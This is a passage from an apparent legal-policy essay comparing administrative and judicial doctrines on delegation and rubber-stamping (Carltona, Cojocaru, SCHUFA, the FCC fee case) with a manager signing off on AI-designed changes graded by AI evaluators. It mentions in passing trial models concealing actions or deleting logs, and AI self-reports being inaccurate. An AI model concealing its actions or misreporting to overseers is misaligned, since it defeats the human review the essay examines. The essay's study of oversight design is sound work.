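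There are decent reasons for the 1941 rule. If officials had to testify about every decision they signed, they would spend much of their time doing so, and their staff might stop writing frank memoranda. But the rule leaves written findings as the main evidence that an official considered a decision, and these have become easy to produce. A language model could write several pages for the manager discussing each objection to a change, even if she had read none of the objections.

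A company that wants its approvals to meet the own-consideration test does not have to copy this rule. It could record which files the manager opened and for how long, and let a reviewer ask her afterwards why she approved the change. The record would show whether she opened the files, though it would not prove that she thought about what she read.

### Carltona: the official's act as the minister's own

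English judges took a different approach. In *Local Government Board v Arlidge* (1915), the House of Lords let a government board decide a housing appeal through its officials and did not require it to show the owner its inspector's report. The US government cited the case in 1936, but Hughes put it aside because it concerned a different kind of administrative action.

The leading English case is *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a food manufacturer's factory, and an assistant secretary at the ministry signed the notice. The company objected that the people to whom the law gave this power had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Greene, who gave the main judgment, reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so their officials normally act for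 them. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's, and the minister must answer for it in Parliament. He would also have to answer there for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

This differs from delegation, in which one person hands a power to another. In *Lewisham Borough Council v Roberts* (1949), which also concerned requisitioning, one of the judges, Jenkins, rejected the word "delegation" because he thought it misdescribed the relationship between ministers and officials. A minister can act only through his officials, so on this view he has not handed them a power.

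Wallace's order would have been much easier to defend under *Carltona*, since it would probably not have mattered whether he opened the record. But *Carltona* has exceptions. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from prison in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order that detained him without trial, and the judges held that the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally, partly because the power was so serious.

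### Whether Carltona can cover a machine

*Carltona* might seem to extend to software. Lord Greene's argument from necessity seems even stronger for an organisation with millions of transcripts to assess than for a wartime ministry. If a minister can answer for choosing an official who was too junior, he can presumably answer for choosing an inadequate AI evaluator.

However, the assistant secretary in *Carltona* also has to answer for the decision. The minister can ask him why he took that factory and not the one next door, and can have him disciplined or moved if the reasons are bad. The assistant secretary knows this when he signs, and he can refuse to sign. An AI evaluator has no post to lose. It can produce an explanation when asked, but Anthropic learned from the break-ins that a model's account of its own beliefs may be wrong.

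Legislators have sometimes dealt with this by requiring a responsible person. Under the UK's Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make decisions about benefits that would otherwise fall to the minister, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament may only have been making sure, but the provision suggests that it did not want to rely on *Carltona* alone. (European data-protection law has its own restrictions on automated decisions.)

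Australia's Federal Court faced a version of the problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax official entered some details into a template system, which generated a letter that appeared to waive the interest on a man's tax debt. He paid the sum in the letter, but the tax office later told him he still owed interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office, reasoning that there had been no decision to waive the interest because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, partly because he expected machines to make more and more government decisions and thought the law should adapt.

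Lord Greene could take for granted that a person had decided to take the factory, a point that the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* brings out. His court only had to settle whose decision it was in law. If an AI evaluator did the assistant secretary's work and the minister never looked at it, the same doctrine would make the outcome the minister's. It would pass the authority test because he would still have to answer for it in Parliament, but no human would have made a judgment that the law could treat as his.

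### Taking advice and giving the decision away

Wallace and the British ministers relied on their own staff. When an agency relies on outsiders, American courts also ask whether it has delegated the decision itself.

In *US Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, had unlawfully left a decision to state regulators. Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of the established companies' local networks their rivals could lease. The FCC found that rivals generally needed access to the switches that route calls for homes and small businesses, but it let state regulators decide, market by market, where they did not need it.

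The court held that an agency can usually delegate decisions to its own staff because the agency clearly remains responsible. Delegating to outsiders, even public ones like the state regulators, blurs responsibility, so the agency needs permission from Congress. It may still ask outsiders to gather facts or give advice, as long as it makes the final decision itself. The judges added that an agency could not rubber-stamp other people's decisions and call them advice, and that a vague claim to have the last word would not be enough.

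An AI evaluator that counts how often a trial model opened a network connection is gathering facts, and one that recommends approval is giving advice. If the manager's company adopts every change the evaluator recommends, the evaluator is in effect deciding, however the company's rules describe its role. A private company may legally do this unless a law on self-improvement requires a human to approve.

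### The phone-fee case

Twenty-one years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for people on low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A private nonprofit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, runs the fund day to day.

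Every quarter this administrator estimates what the fund will spend and adds up the revenue forecasts the companies send in. The FCC then divides the projected spending by the projected revenue to get a percentage called the contribution factor. If the factor is 25 percent, a company that expects $100 million in revenue pays $25 million, which it may recover from its customers. The factor rose from below 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent by 2025, partly because revenue from phone calls shrank.

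The FCC has 14 days to change the factor after publishing it. If it does nothing, the factor is "deemed approved" under its regulation. In December 2021 the FCC proposed a factor of 25.2 percent for the following quarter. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, asked the FCC to set it at zero. The FCC did not respond, and 25.2 percent took effect.

Consumers' Research sued and lost at first. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit rejected its challenge because the administrator was wholly subordinate to the FCC, as the *Harvard Law Review* recounts in *Article I Leading Case*. The Sixth Circuit rejected the same challenge in *Consumers’ Research, et al. v. FCC, et al*. The full Fifth Circuit then reheard the case its panel had decided and reversed by nine votes to seven, as Bloomberg Law's *Telecom Subsidy Case Is Part of Bigger Push to Curb Agency Power* reported. Judge Oldham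 (2024), writing for the majority, described a chain in which Congress gave its taxing power to the FCC, the FCC gave it to a private corporation, and the corporation relied on phone companies. He suspected that the administrator had the final say in practice. He did not decide whether either transfer was unconstitutional alone, but held that the combination was, in part because the public could not tell whom to blame for the fee.

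The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with two earlier ones about coal. In 1936 the justices had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later they upheld a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, because a government agency could approve, reject or change the proposals. Kagan thought the administrator was clearly like the coal boards in the second case. The FCC appoints the administrator's directors and approves its budget, and anyone who objects to one of the administrator's actions can ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh.

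Kagan also thought that Consumers' Research had misunderstood the 14 days. Before they begin, the FCC has received and reviewed the projections, changed them if necessary, and calculated and published the factor. If it then stays silent, it only gives up an extra opportunity to reconsider. A company might have a similar rule, under which an AI-designed change takes effect unless a manager objects within two weeks. Kagan's argument would not support treating the manager's silence as approval if nobody had reviewed the change before the two weeks began.

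Kagan did not ask whether any of the FCC's commissioners had studied the projections. In this respect her reasoning is closer to *Carltona* than to the first *Morgan* decision, although setting the factor involves no "full hearing" of the kind Wallace had to give. The notice for one quarter in 2025 has a number beginning with "DA", the FCC's label for actions that staff take under delegated authority, so the commissioners may well not have looked at it.

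### Approval "regardless of how freely given"

Consumers' Research also argued that the FCC approved the projections so automatically that it was only rubber-stamping them. Kagan replied that the law did not depend on how often the FCC changed a figure. It was enough that the administrator's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's agreement, "regardless of how freely given". This is hard to reconcile with the warning about rubber-stamping in *US Telecom*, at least if an agency can meet Kagan's standard by agreeing to everything. But the two cases raised different legal questions. *US Telecom* was about whether Congress had authorised the FCC to hand over a decision, and Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in his dissent that Consumers' Research had not pressed that argument about the administrator.

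Kagan explained, in part, that the FCC might rarely reject the administrator's projections for reasons other than inattention. Former commissioners had told the justices that the administrator shared its projections informally before submitting them, so the two could settle disagreements privately. There may also have been little to disagree about, because the FCC's rules left the administrator so little discretion.

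She was right that the rate is ambiguous. If 1 in 100 of an AI evaluator's recommendations is bad, a careful manager who catches every bad one will still approve 40 in a row about two times in three. A run of 400 approvals would be more suspicious, since that manager would produce one only about 2 percent of the time. But this assumes that someone knows how often the evaluator is wrong, and nobody knows that if the manager's approvals are the only check on it.

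Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have struck down the scheme for a different reason, arguing that Congress had given the FCC a power to tax without setting a rate or a firm limit. Since that was enough to decide the case, he did not rule on the administrator's role, but he noted that most of the administrator's directors represent the industry or groups that benefit from the subsidies, which some outside parties saw as a conflict of interest. The justices therefore did not split over whether the FCC's approval was real. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the Constitution contained a separate rule against delegating to private parties.

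The decision remained the FCC's own because the FCC controlled the administrator's work and could refuse the result. Adding up the companies' revenue forecasts is arithmetic. Estimating the spending takes more effort, but FCC rules determine who is eligible for a subsidy and how to calculate it. If a rule is unclear or does not cover a situation, the administrator must ask the FCC rather than decide for itself.

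AI evaluators rarely work under a restriction like that. A rubric for grading transcripts might require the evaluator to fail any run in which the trial model concealed something. The evaluator then has to decide whether a deleted log file or an incomplete answer counts as concealment, and it may settle hundreds of such questions across 4,000 transcripts without referring any to a person. The manager who signs off can reject the result, as the FCC could. But she has not decided what the rubric means in the doubtful cases, and she may not know which cases were doubtful or whether there were any.

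## Judges and arbitrators who sign text they did not write

Judges often sign text that someone else drafted, as Henry Wallace did with his Bureau's findings. Sometimes a lawyer for the winning side drafts it. Courts in Canada and the United States have had to decide when such a ruling still counts as the judge's own, and judges elsewhere have since faced the same question about text from AI systems.

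### 321 paragraphs out of 368

Justice Joel Groves copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in a British Columbia trial judgment almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without saying so, as York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) recounts. He wrote 40 himself and mixed his words with theirs in the other seven. The plaintiffs were Eric Cojocaru, who suffered brain damage during his birth in 2001 after his mother's uterus ruptured, and his mother. They had sued the hospital, a nurse and three doctors. After a 30-day trial, Groves found all five liable and awarded about $4 million.

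Two of the three judges who heard the first appeal ordered a new trial because they were not satisfied that Groves had reached his own conclusions. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin began from the presumption that a judge has decided independently and impartially, which anyone challenging a judgment must rebut with strong evidence. The test is whether the copying would convince a reasonable and well-informed observer that the judge had not thought the case through independently.

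Copying matters under this test only as evidence of what the judge was thinking. BC Injury Law's *The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying* reproduces a passage in which McLachlin wrote that a judge could copy extensively from the briefs and still assess every argument impartially. Nobody expects judges to be original, so she saw no reason to hold them to the plagiarism rules that bind academics and novelists.

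Groves had left some evidence of his own thinking. He changed the damages the plaintiffs had asked for, stated his final conclusions in his own words and rejected some of the plaintiffs' main arguments. Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?* quotes McLachlin's view that these rejections showed he had considered the issues independently. They are decent evidence, since the plaintiffs' lawyers are unlikely to have written those passages, but mainly about the points on which he departed from the draft. A judge could think hard about the damages and still adopt twenty paragraphs on a nurse's negligence without much thought. The justices read the judgment as a whole, which makes such uneven attention hard to detect.

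The justices then reviewed Groves's findings and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. Groves had blamed the nurse, for example, for reacting too slowly to the rupture, although nobody could have delivered the boy in time to prevent the damage. By the justices' account, Groves had thought for himself and had been wrong about most of the people he held liable. A signer can therefore pass a test very like the own-consideration test and still approve a bad draft.

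I would not read the case as showing that the test is easy to apply.

Two experienced appeal judges had read the same 368 paragraphs and concluded that the reasoning was not the trial judge's own. The presumption probably decided the outcome, because a judgment that is 87 percent copied would otherwise be hard to defend. McLachlin herself advised judges to use their own words in complex cases, because writing helps ensure that they have worked through the issues.

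### Findings drafted by the winning side

American trial judges have sometimes announced who won and then asked the winner's lawyers to write the findings of fact. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit repeated earlier warnings against this practice in *Holsey v. Armour Co* (1982) and remarked on the adversarial tone of such findings.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the practice in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson was the only woman among eight applicants to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme. The city hired a man, and she sued. The trial judge sent the parties a short memorandum explaining why she had won, and asked her lawyer to expand it into full findings. The city objected at length to the lawyer's draft, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft.

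LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) describes a case in which the Fourth Circuit scrutinised the record unusually closely because of how the judge had prepared his opinion. Justice Byron White also criticised judges who adopt the winning side's draft word for word, but he held that even those findings are the court's own, so an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. He saw no reason to doubt that this judge had reached his own conclusions.

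The order of events in *Anderson* is better evidence of independent thought than anything in *Cojocaru*. The judge had committed himself to a result and reasons before the lawyer started drafting, and the losing side saw the draft in time to challenge it. Wallace's opponents did not have that chance. But White's general rule is much more lenient than these facts required, because it gives the same protection to a judge who signs the winner's draft unchanged.

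### A judge who did not hear the witnesses

In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the problem was what evidence the judge had seen. Herman Raddatz, who faced a firearms charge, wanted to exclude statements he had made to federal agents. He said the agents had promised to have the charge dropped if he cooperated. A magistrate, a judicial officer who assists the trial judge, heard the witnesses, believed the agents and recommended admitting the statements. The trial judge read the transcript, heard the lawyers argue and accepted the recommendation without hearing the witnesses himself.

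Raddatz argued that nobody could fairly decide whom to believe from a transcript. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. The statute required the judge to make a fresh determination of any finding that a party disputed. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed out that Congress had not required a new hearing, and that the judge could choose how much weight to give the magistrate's view. The judge could also have recalled the witnesses.

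Burger added in a footnote that, without hearing the witnesses, a judge was unlikely to reject a magistrate's view of who was truthful, and that doing so could raise serious constitutional questions. In practice, a judge can accept the recommendation after reading only the papers, but needs to do much more work to reject it.

The manager who reviews an AI-designed change faces the same imbalance. She can approve it in an afternoon based on the summary. To overrule the AI evaluator's finding that the trial model concealed nothing, she would probably want to read the doubtful transcripts, and might have to delay the change for a week. She is free to decide otherwise, as the own-consideration test requires, but overruling the evaluator takes far more work than approving. A company could reduce this imbalance by letting her postpone approval without giving a reason.

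### A judge who asked ChatGPT

In January 2023 a Colombian judge ruled on whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic boy's treatment. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico* identifies the judge as Juan Manuel Padilla. He upheld a lower court's December decision in favor of the boy's mother, and his ruling included answers from ChatGPT.

The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) explains that Colombia's Constitutional Court took up the matter to determine whether a judge or an AI system had decided the case, and whether the reasons were sound or the product of AI errors. The judges went through Padilla's ruling in order. He first stated the position he would defend, then identified the relevant constitutional provisions and a precedent with matching facts. He applied these to the boy and concluded that the fees were a barrier to his care.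 He announced that he would question ChatGPT, and copied out its answers, only after reaching that conclusion.

The judges held that ChatGPT had not replaced Padilla, because he had already reasoned his way to a decision. They upheld the ruling on this point and expanded the transport help that the insurer had to provide. They also found that Padilla had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility. He had, however, protected the family's privacy by keeping personal details out of his questions.

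The court set twelve principles for future cases, including disclosure, verification, human control and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. It also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers Colombia's courts, to issue guidance within four months. The Consejo published a plain-language guide to the judgment (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024) as part of the effort to bring it to every court in the country.

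The order of paragraphs in a ruling is fairly weak evidence of the order in which the judge thought. Padilla could have asked ChatGPT before writing the ruling, and the text would look the same. The December decision is more convincing because it shows that another judge had reached the main result without relying on Padilla's exchange with ChatGPT. The precedent Padilla cited also supported his conclusion, whether or not ChatGPT agreed.

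### Two arbitrators accused of outsourcing

An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties to a dispute agree to accept. John LaPaglia, a customer of the video-game store Steam, lost an arbitration against Steam's owner, Valve, in January 2025. That April he asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, alleging that the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, had outsourced his role to AI.

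Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reports LaPaglia's allegations that Saydah said he used AI to write articles, and that he wanted to decide quickly because he had a trip to the Galápagos Islands coming up. Saydah issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, a rate of about two pages a day, which a person can manage without AI.

LaPaglia's other evidence came from the award. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes his complaint that Saydah had included facts nobody had presented, among them a claim that the children's game platform Roblox was succeeding with horror elements. A law clerk on LaPaglia's side then asked ChatGPT whether a person had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had. This adds almost nothing, since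 nobody had shown that ChatGPT could tell AI writing from human writing. The unpresented facts are better evidence of carelessness, but people also misremember things and put them in documents.

Valve replied that LaPaglia's own petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. In December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction because the dispute did not involve more than $75,000. She did not rule on whether Saydah had used AI, or whether that would have mattered.

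A Canadian judge answered the second question four months later. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care provider and its trade association challenged an award by the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot. He had dismissed their claim for about $1.2 million against a public health authority because they had missed a 90-day deadline. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court found that all the scholarship and case law Jeanniot relied on for his own reasoning was fictitious. The case numbers belonged to unrelated decisions.

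Sheehan could not cancel the award just because it was wrong, but he could cancel it if Jeanniot had seriously departed from the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen Jeanniot and could expect him to decide the case himself. Sheehan accepted that an arbitrator may use research assistants and AI tools if the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons. He cancelled the award because he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

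Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) quotes a different account that Jeanniot gave to a trade publication. He said he had drafted the award from his own assessment and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, he had reached his conclusion before using AI, as Padilla had.

Sheehan called his own conclusion inevitable, which seems too strong. The invented citations prove that Jeanniot did not check them, but a man who had honestly made up his mind and wanted footnotes could have produced the same award. Sheehan's fallback argument was better. He said Jeanniot might have changed his mind if he had looked for real authorities and read them, and he quoted an earlier appeal ruling's observation that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. Jeanniot's award had no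 case law or scholarship behind it apart from the invented authorities, whereas Padilla's ruling would have stood without ChatGPT's answers.

Jeanniot's result may still have been defensible. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract, and Sheehan rejected the argument that the award was contrary to public policy. The award was set aside even though it might have been right. Groves was wrong about four defendants, but his judgment still counted as his own.

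Part of the explanation is that a higher court could correct Groves's mistakes, while no court could review the merits of Jeanniot's award, so the parties depended entirely on the care he took. Sheehan noted that a decision open to fuller review might survive a similar breach. Approving an AI-designed change is closer to the arbitration if the company cannot easily reverse the change, for instance because it has already used the new model to build others.

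### Evidence of independent thought in a company

Groves sat through 30 days of evidence and heard both sides before he copied anything. The manager may know nothing about the trial model beyond what is in the summary. If she copies 87 percent of her reasons from it, it is much less safe to assume that she considered the rest of the evidence.

She also cannot do quite what Padilla did, because he had the file and the law in front of him before he turned to ChatGPT, whereas AI evaluators produced most of her evidence. But she could read a few dozen random transcripts and write her provisional view in a dated note before opening the evaluator's recommendation. If she later changed her mind, she could record which finding persuaded her. If the company kept the note, this record would be more informative than the order of paragraphs in a finished document.

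Changes to the evaluator's draft would also help show that the signer used her own judgment, if they affected the decision. Suppose the evaluator recommends adopting the change for every model, but she approves it for only one small model because the tests of the larger ones were too short. She has probably thought about the scope of the approval. Rewording some sentences would be weaker evidence, because she could do that while thinking only about the prose.

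The losing side is harder to reproduce in a company. The fictitious authorities in Quebec came to light in a challenge by parties with $1.2 million at stake. When a manager approves a change, the people it might harm usually do not know that she is deciding. The company could appoint someone to argue against the change, show that person the draft approval, and require the manager to answer the objections herself. Anthropic's stress-testing team did some of this work for Claude Opus 4.6.

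The health authority cited cases in which Canada's Federal Court had rejected challenges to immigration decisions made with Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays applicants' information. Sheehan distinguished those cases because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. The immigration department had also stated that Chinook did not use AI for decisions and that officers always reviewed everything an applicant submitted, whereas no manager could truthfully claim to have reviewed all of 4,000 transcripts.

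Canadian courts presume that judges have done their duty, partly because judges swear an oath to decide fairly and their authority depends on being trusted to do so. In *Cojocaru*, the defendants therefore had to show that Groves had not considered the case. A manager whose employer profits from the approval has a weaker claim to the same presumption, so a regulator could reasonably ask her to show that she considered the change.

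## SCHUFA: when a credit score counts as the decision

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may already require a company that uses software to decide about people to show that a person really took part. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

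A company may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities warned companies against getting around the word "solely" by paying someone to click "confirm" on every case. They said a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she should consider all the relevant data. Five years later, the EU's highest court reached a similar result without examining what any reviewer had done.

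### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

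The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

SCHUFA's position seems sensible, because a score has no effect until someone acts on it. The bank also easily passes the authority test, since only it can refuse the loan and the customer will complain to it.

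In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU disagreed with SCHUFA. It divided Article 22 into three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was true of the score because software produced it. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU held that a score with this "determining role" was itself the decision.

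The second step treats the score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the decision. If the refusal were the decision, a court would have to find out whether a bank employee thought about the application. But no human took part in the score, whatever happened at the bank afterwards, so the judges never had to ask about anyone's state of mind, which had caused so much trouble in the *Morgan* cases.

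### The gap between the agency and the bank

The judges read Article 22 this way to stop companies from getting around it by splitting the work between them. If calculating the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would have no obligations to OQ under the article because it had made no decision, and the bank could point to the employee who had signed the refusal.

Even if the bank's refusal had counted as automated, OQ would have gained little. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the duty to provide it would have fallen on the bank, and banks generally do not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score. SCHUFA could have explained the score but would have had no duty to do so. The US Department of Agriculture had divided its work in much the same way in 1933, when Tugwell heard the arguments and Wallace signed the order.

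The CJEU treated the score as the decision, which put the duty to explain it on the company that knew how it was calculated. Calculating such a score became unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden judges had to decide whether German law authorised it. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how companies use scores, not how they produce them. In 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman who could not get a cheap mobile-phone contract, the CJEU added that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

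### Finding the decision in a longer chain

Article 22 would rarely apply to an AI-designed change in how a company trains its models, because approving the change is not a decision about a particular person. But the manager who signs is in a similar position to the bank. She can repeat the summary, but she usually cannot explain why the AI evaluator passed a particular transcript. If she approves nearly every change that scores above a certain mark, by the CJEU's reasoning the evaluator's score counts as the decision. A regulator should then question the people who wrote the rubric and chose the evaluator.

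A chain of assessment has more steps than OQ's case, so the outcome could in effect be decided even earlier, before the final sign-off. Suppose a scanner flags some changes as dangerous, the analyst's summary recommends rejecting 95 percent of them, and the manager follows 98 percent of those recommendations. At least 93 percent of flagged changes are then rejected, although two people considered each change after the scanner did and both could truthfully describe the step before theirs as advice.

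The Wiesbaden court found only that a low score almost always led to refusal. A high score may not have guaranteed a loan. With AI-designed changes, the greater danger is a wrong approval, so a regulator would need to know how often a good score leads to approval. Even if an evaluator's warnings always stop a change, the manager might still have plenty of room to judge the changes it passes.

Awkwardly, whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on what someone else does with it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the court relied on a factual finding about lenders' behaviour to show that the score was a decision. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same scores to two banks. One rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while the other studies their accounts and lends to 40 of them. SCHUFA would be making a decision about the first bank's applicants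 but probably not about the second's, and it might not know which bank was which.

The judges also did not ask whether the banks were right to follow the score. They treated how often the banks followed it as close to decisive, whereas Justice Kagan, in the phone-fee case, thought it legally irrelevant how often the FCC accepted its administrator's figures. The difference makes some sense because Kagan was asking whether the FCC had kept control of the administrator, while the CJEU wanted to protect a person who had no control over anyone. A rule on self-improvement exists mainly to protect people outside the company, so the CJEU's approach seems the better model for it. That approach would sometimes apply to a careful manager who agrees with a good evaluator, but this is acceptable if the consequence is that somebody inspects the evaluator.

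### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers at Uber. The company had blocked the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged possible fraud. The drivers argued that Uber had dismissed them by algorithm. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed each case and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

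A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal judges did not, at least for the fraud dismissals they treated as automated. They concluded that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had or what they did. Uber therefore had to tell the drivers more about how it had reached the decisions.

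The burden of proof probably mattered a great deal. In *Cojocaru*, the defendants had to prove that Justice Groves had not thought about the case. In Amsterdam, Uber had to describe the Kraków team's work, and it had the records. The drivers did not have to prove that the team was inattentive, which would have been almost impossible from outside.

A second reviewer can also add much less than expected. If both reviewers saw only the fraud alert and a few lines of data that the software had chosen, the second would mostly have repeated the first one's assessment. The same would be true if the manager asked a colleague to countersign after reading the same summary.

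### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Britain has since written a version of this standard into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose automated-decision rules took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was produced by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

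The Act also makes full automation easier. Companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A company that fails the test can therefore usually continue, but it must provide these safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it. The same dispute could arise under the Act, because involvement "in the taking of the decision" could mean involvement in the score or in the refusal.

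The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, had worked out much of the detail in AI guidance that predates the Act. It advised that reviewers should weigh and interpret a system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The ICO went further than most of the other rules by warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

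### What the EU requires of overseers, and from when

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through system design. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include most software for assessing creditworthiness. The companies that build these systems must enable the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

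Nearly all of these duties concern what an overseer is able to do. A loan officer who knows all about automation bias could still accept every score without anyone breaching Article 14. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported an agreement in May to start the duties for credit-scoring systems on 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products in August 2028. The change has been in force since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). An AI system that grades other AI systems is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 will not normally cover the manager's evaluator even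 once the rules apply.

Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed a revision in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that it would move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. Member states were also reluctant. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presidency note from April, proposes keeping the ban with its limited exceptions, but clarifying that full automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This could help a bank automate its lending, because it would no longer have to argue that it could not employ a loan officer.

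The member states agreed their negotiating position in October. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, so the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it still apply. The debate has mostly been about when full automation is lawful and has done little to settle how much a person must do before a decision stops being automated.

### A letter without a decision behind it

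In the SCHUFA case, the judges held that there was a decision even though no person had made one. Australia's Federal Court reached roughly the opposite result in *Pintarich*, the case about the computer-generated tax letter. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included the interest.

The two judges in the majority held that a decision normally requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. On their view, the letter was an outward act with no conclusion behind it, so Pintarich could not hold the tax office to it.

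Apart from his point about automation, Justice Kerr thought this gave officials too much freedom to disown their letters. A taxpayer cannot know what an official was thinking. If the official can disown a letter by saying it doesn't match what he was thinking, nobody can safely rely on official letters.

Kerr has the better argument about the taxpayer, who had done nothing wrong and had paid what the letter asked. But the majority's reasoning is more useful for a rule that requires human approval. Suppose the manager enters a test score into a template and the software produces a certificate stating that she approves the change, though she never considered whether to approve it. Under the majority's approach, the certificate would not count as approval, and the company would have broken the rule by adopting the change.

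A regulator could combine the two views by holding the company responsible for everything that followed from the certificate, as Kerr would, while refusing to accept the certificate as evidence that a human had approved anything. The company would then gain nothing by automating the signature, and it could not avoid blame by revealing later that nobody had thought about the change.

### Four conditions for a real reviewer

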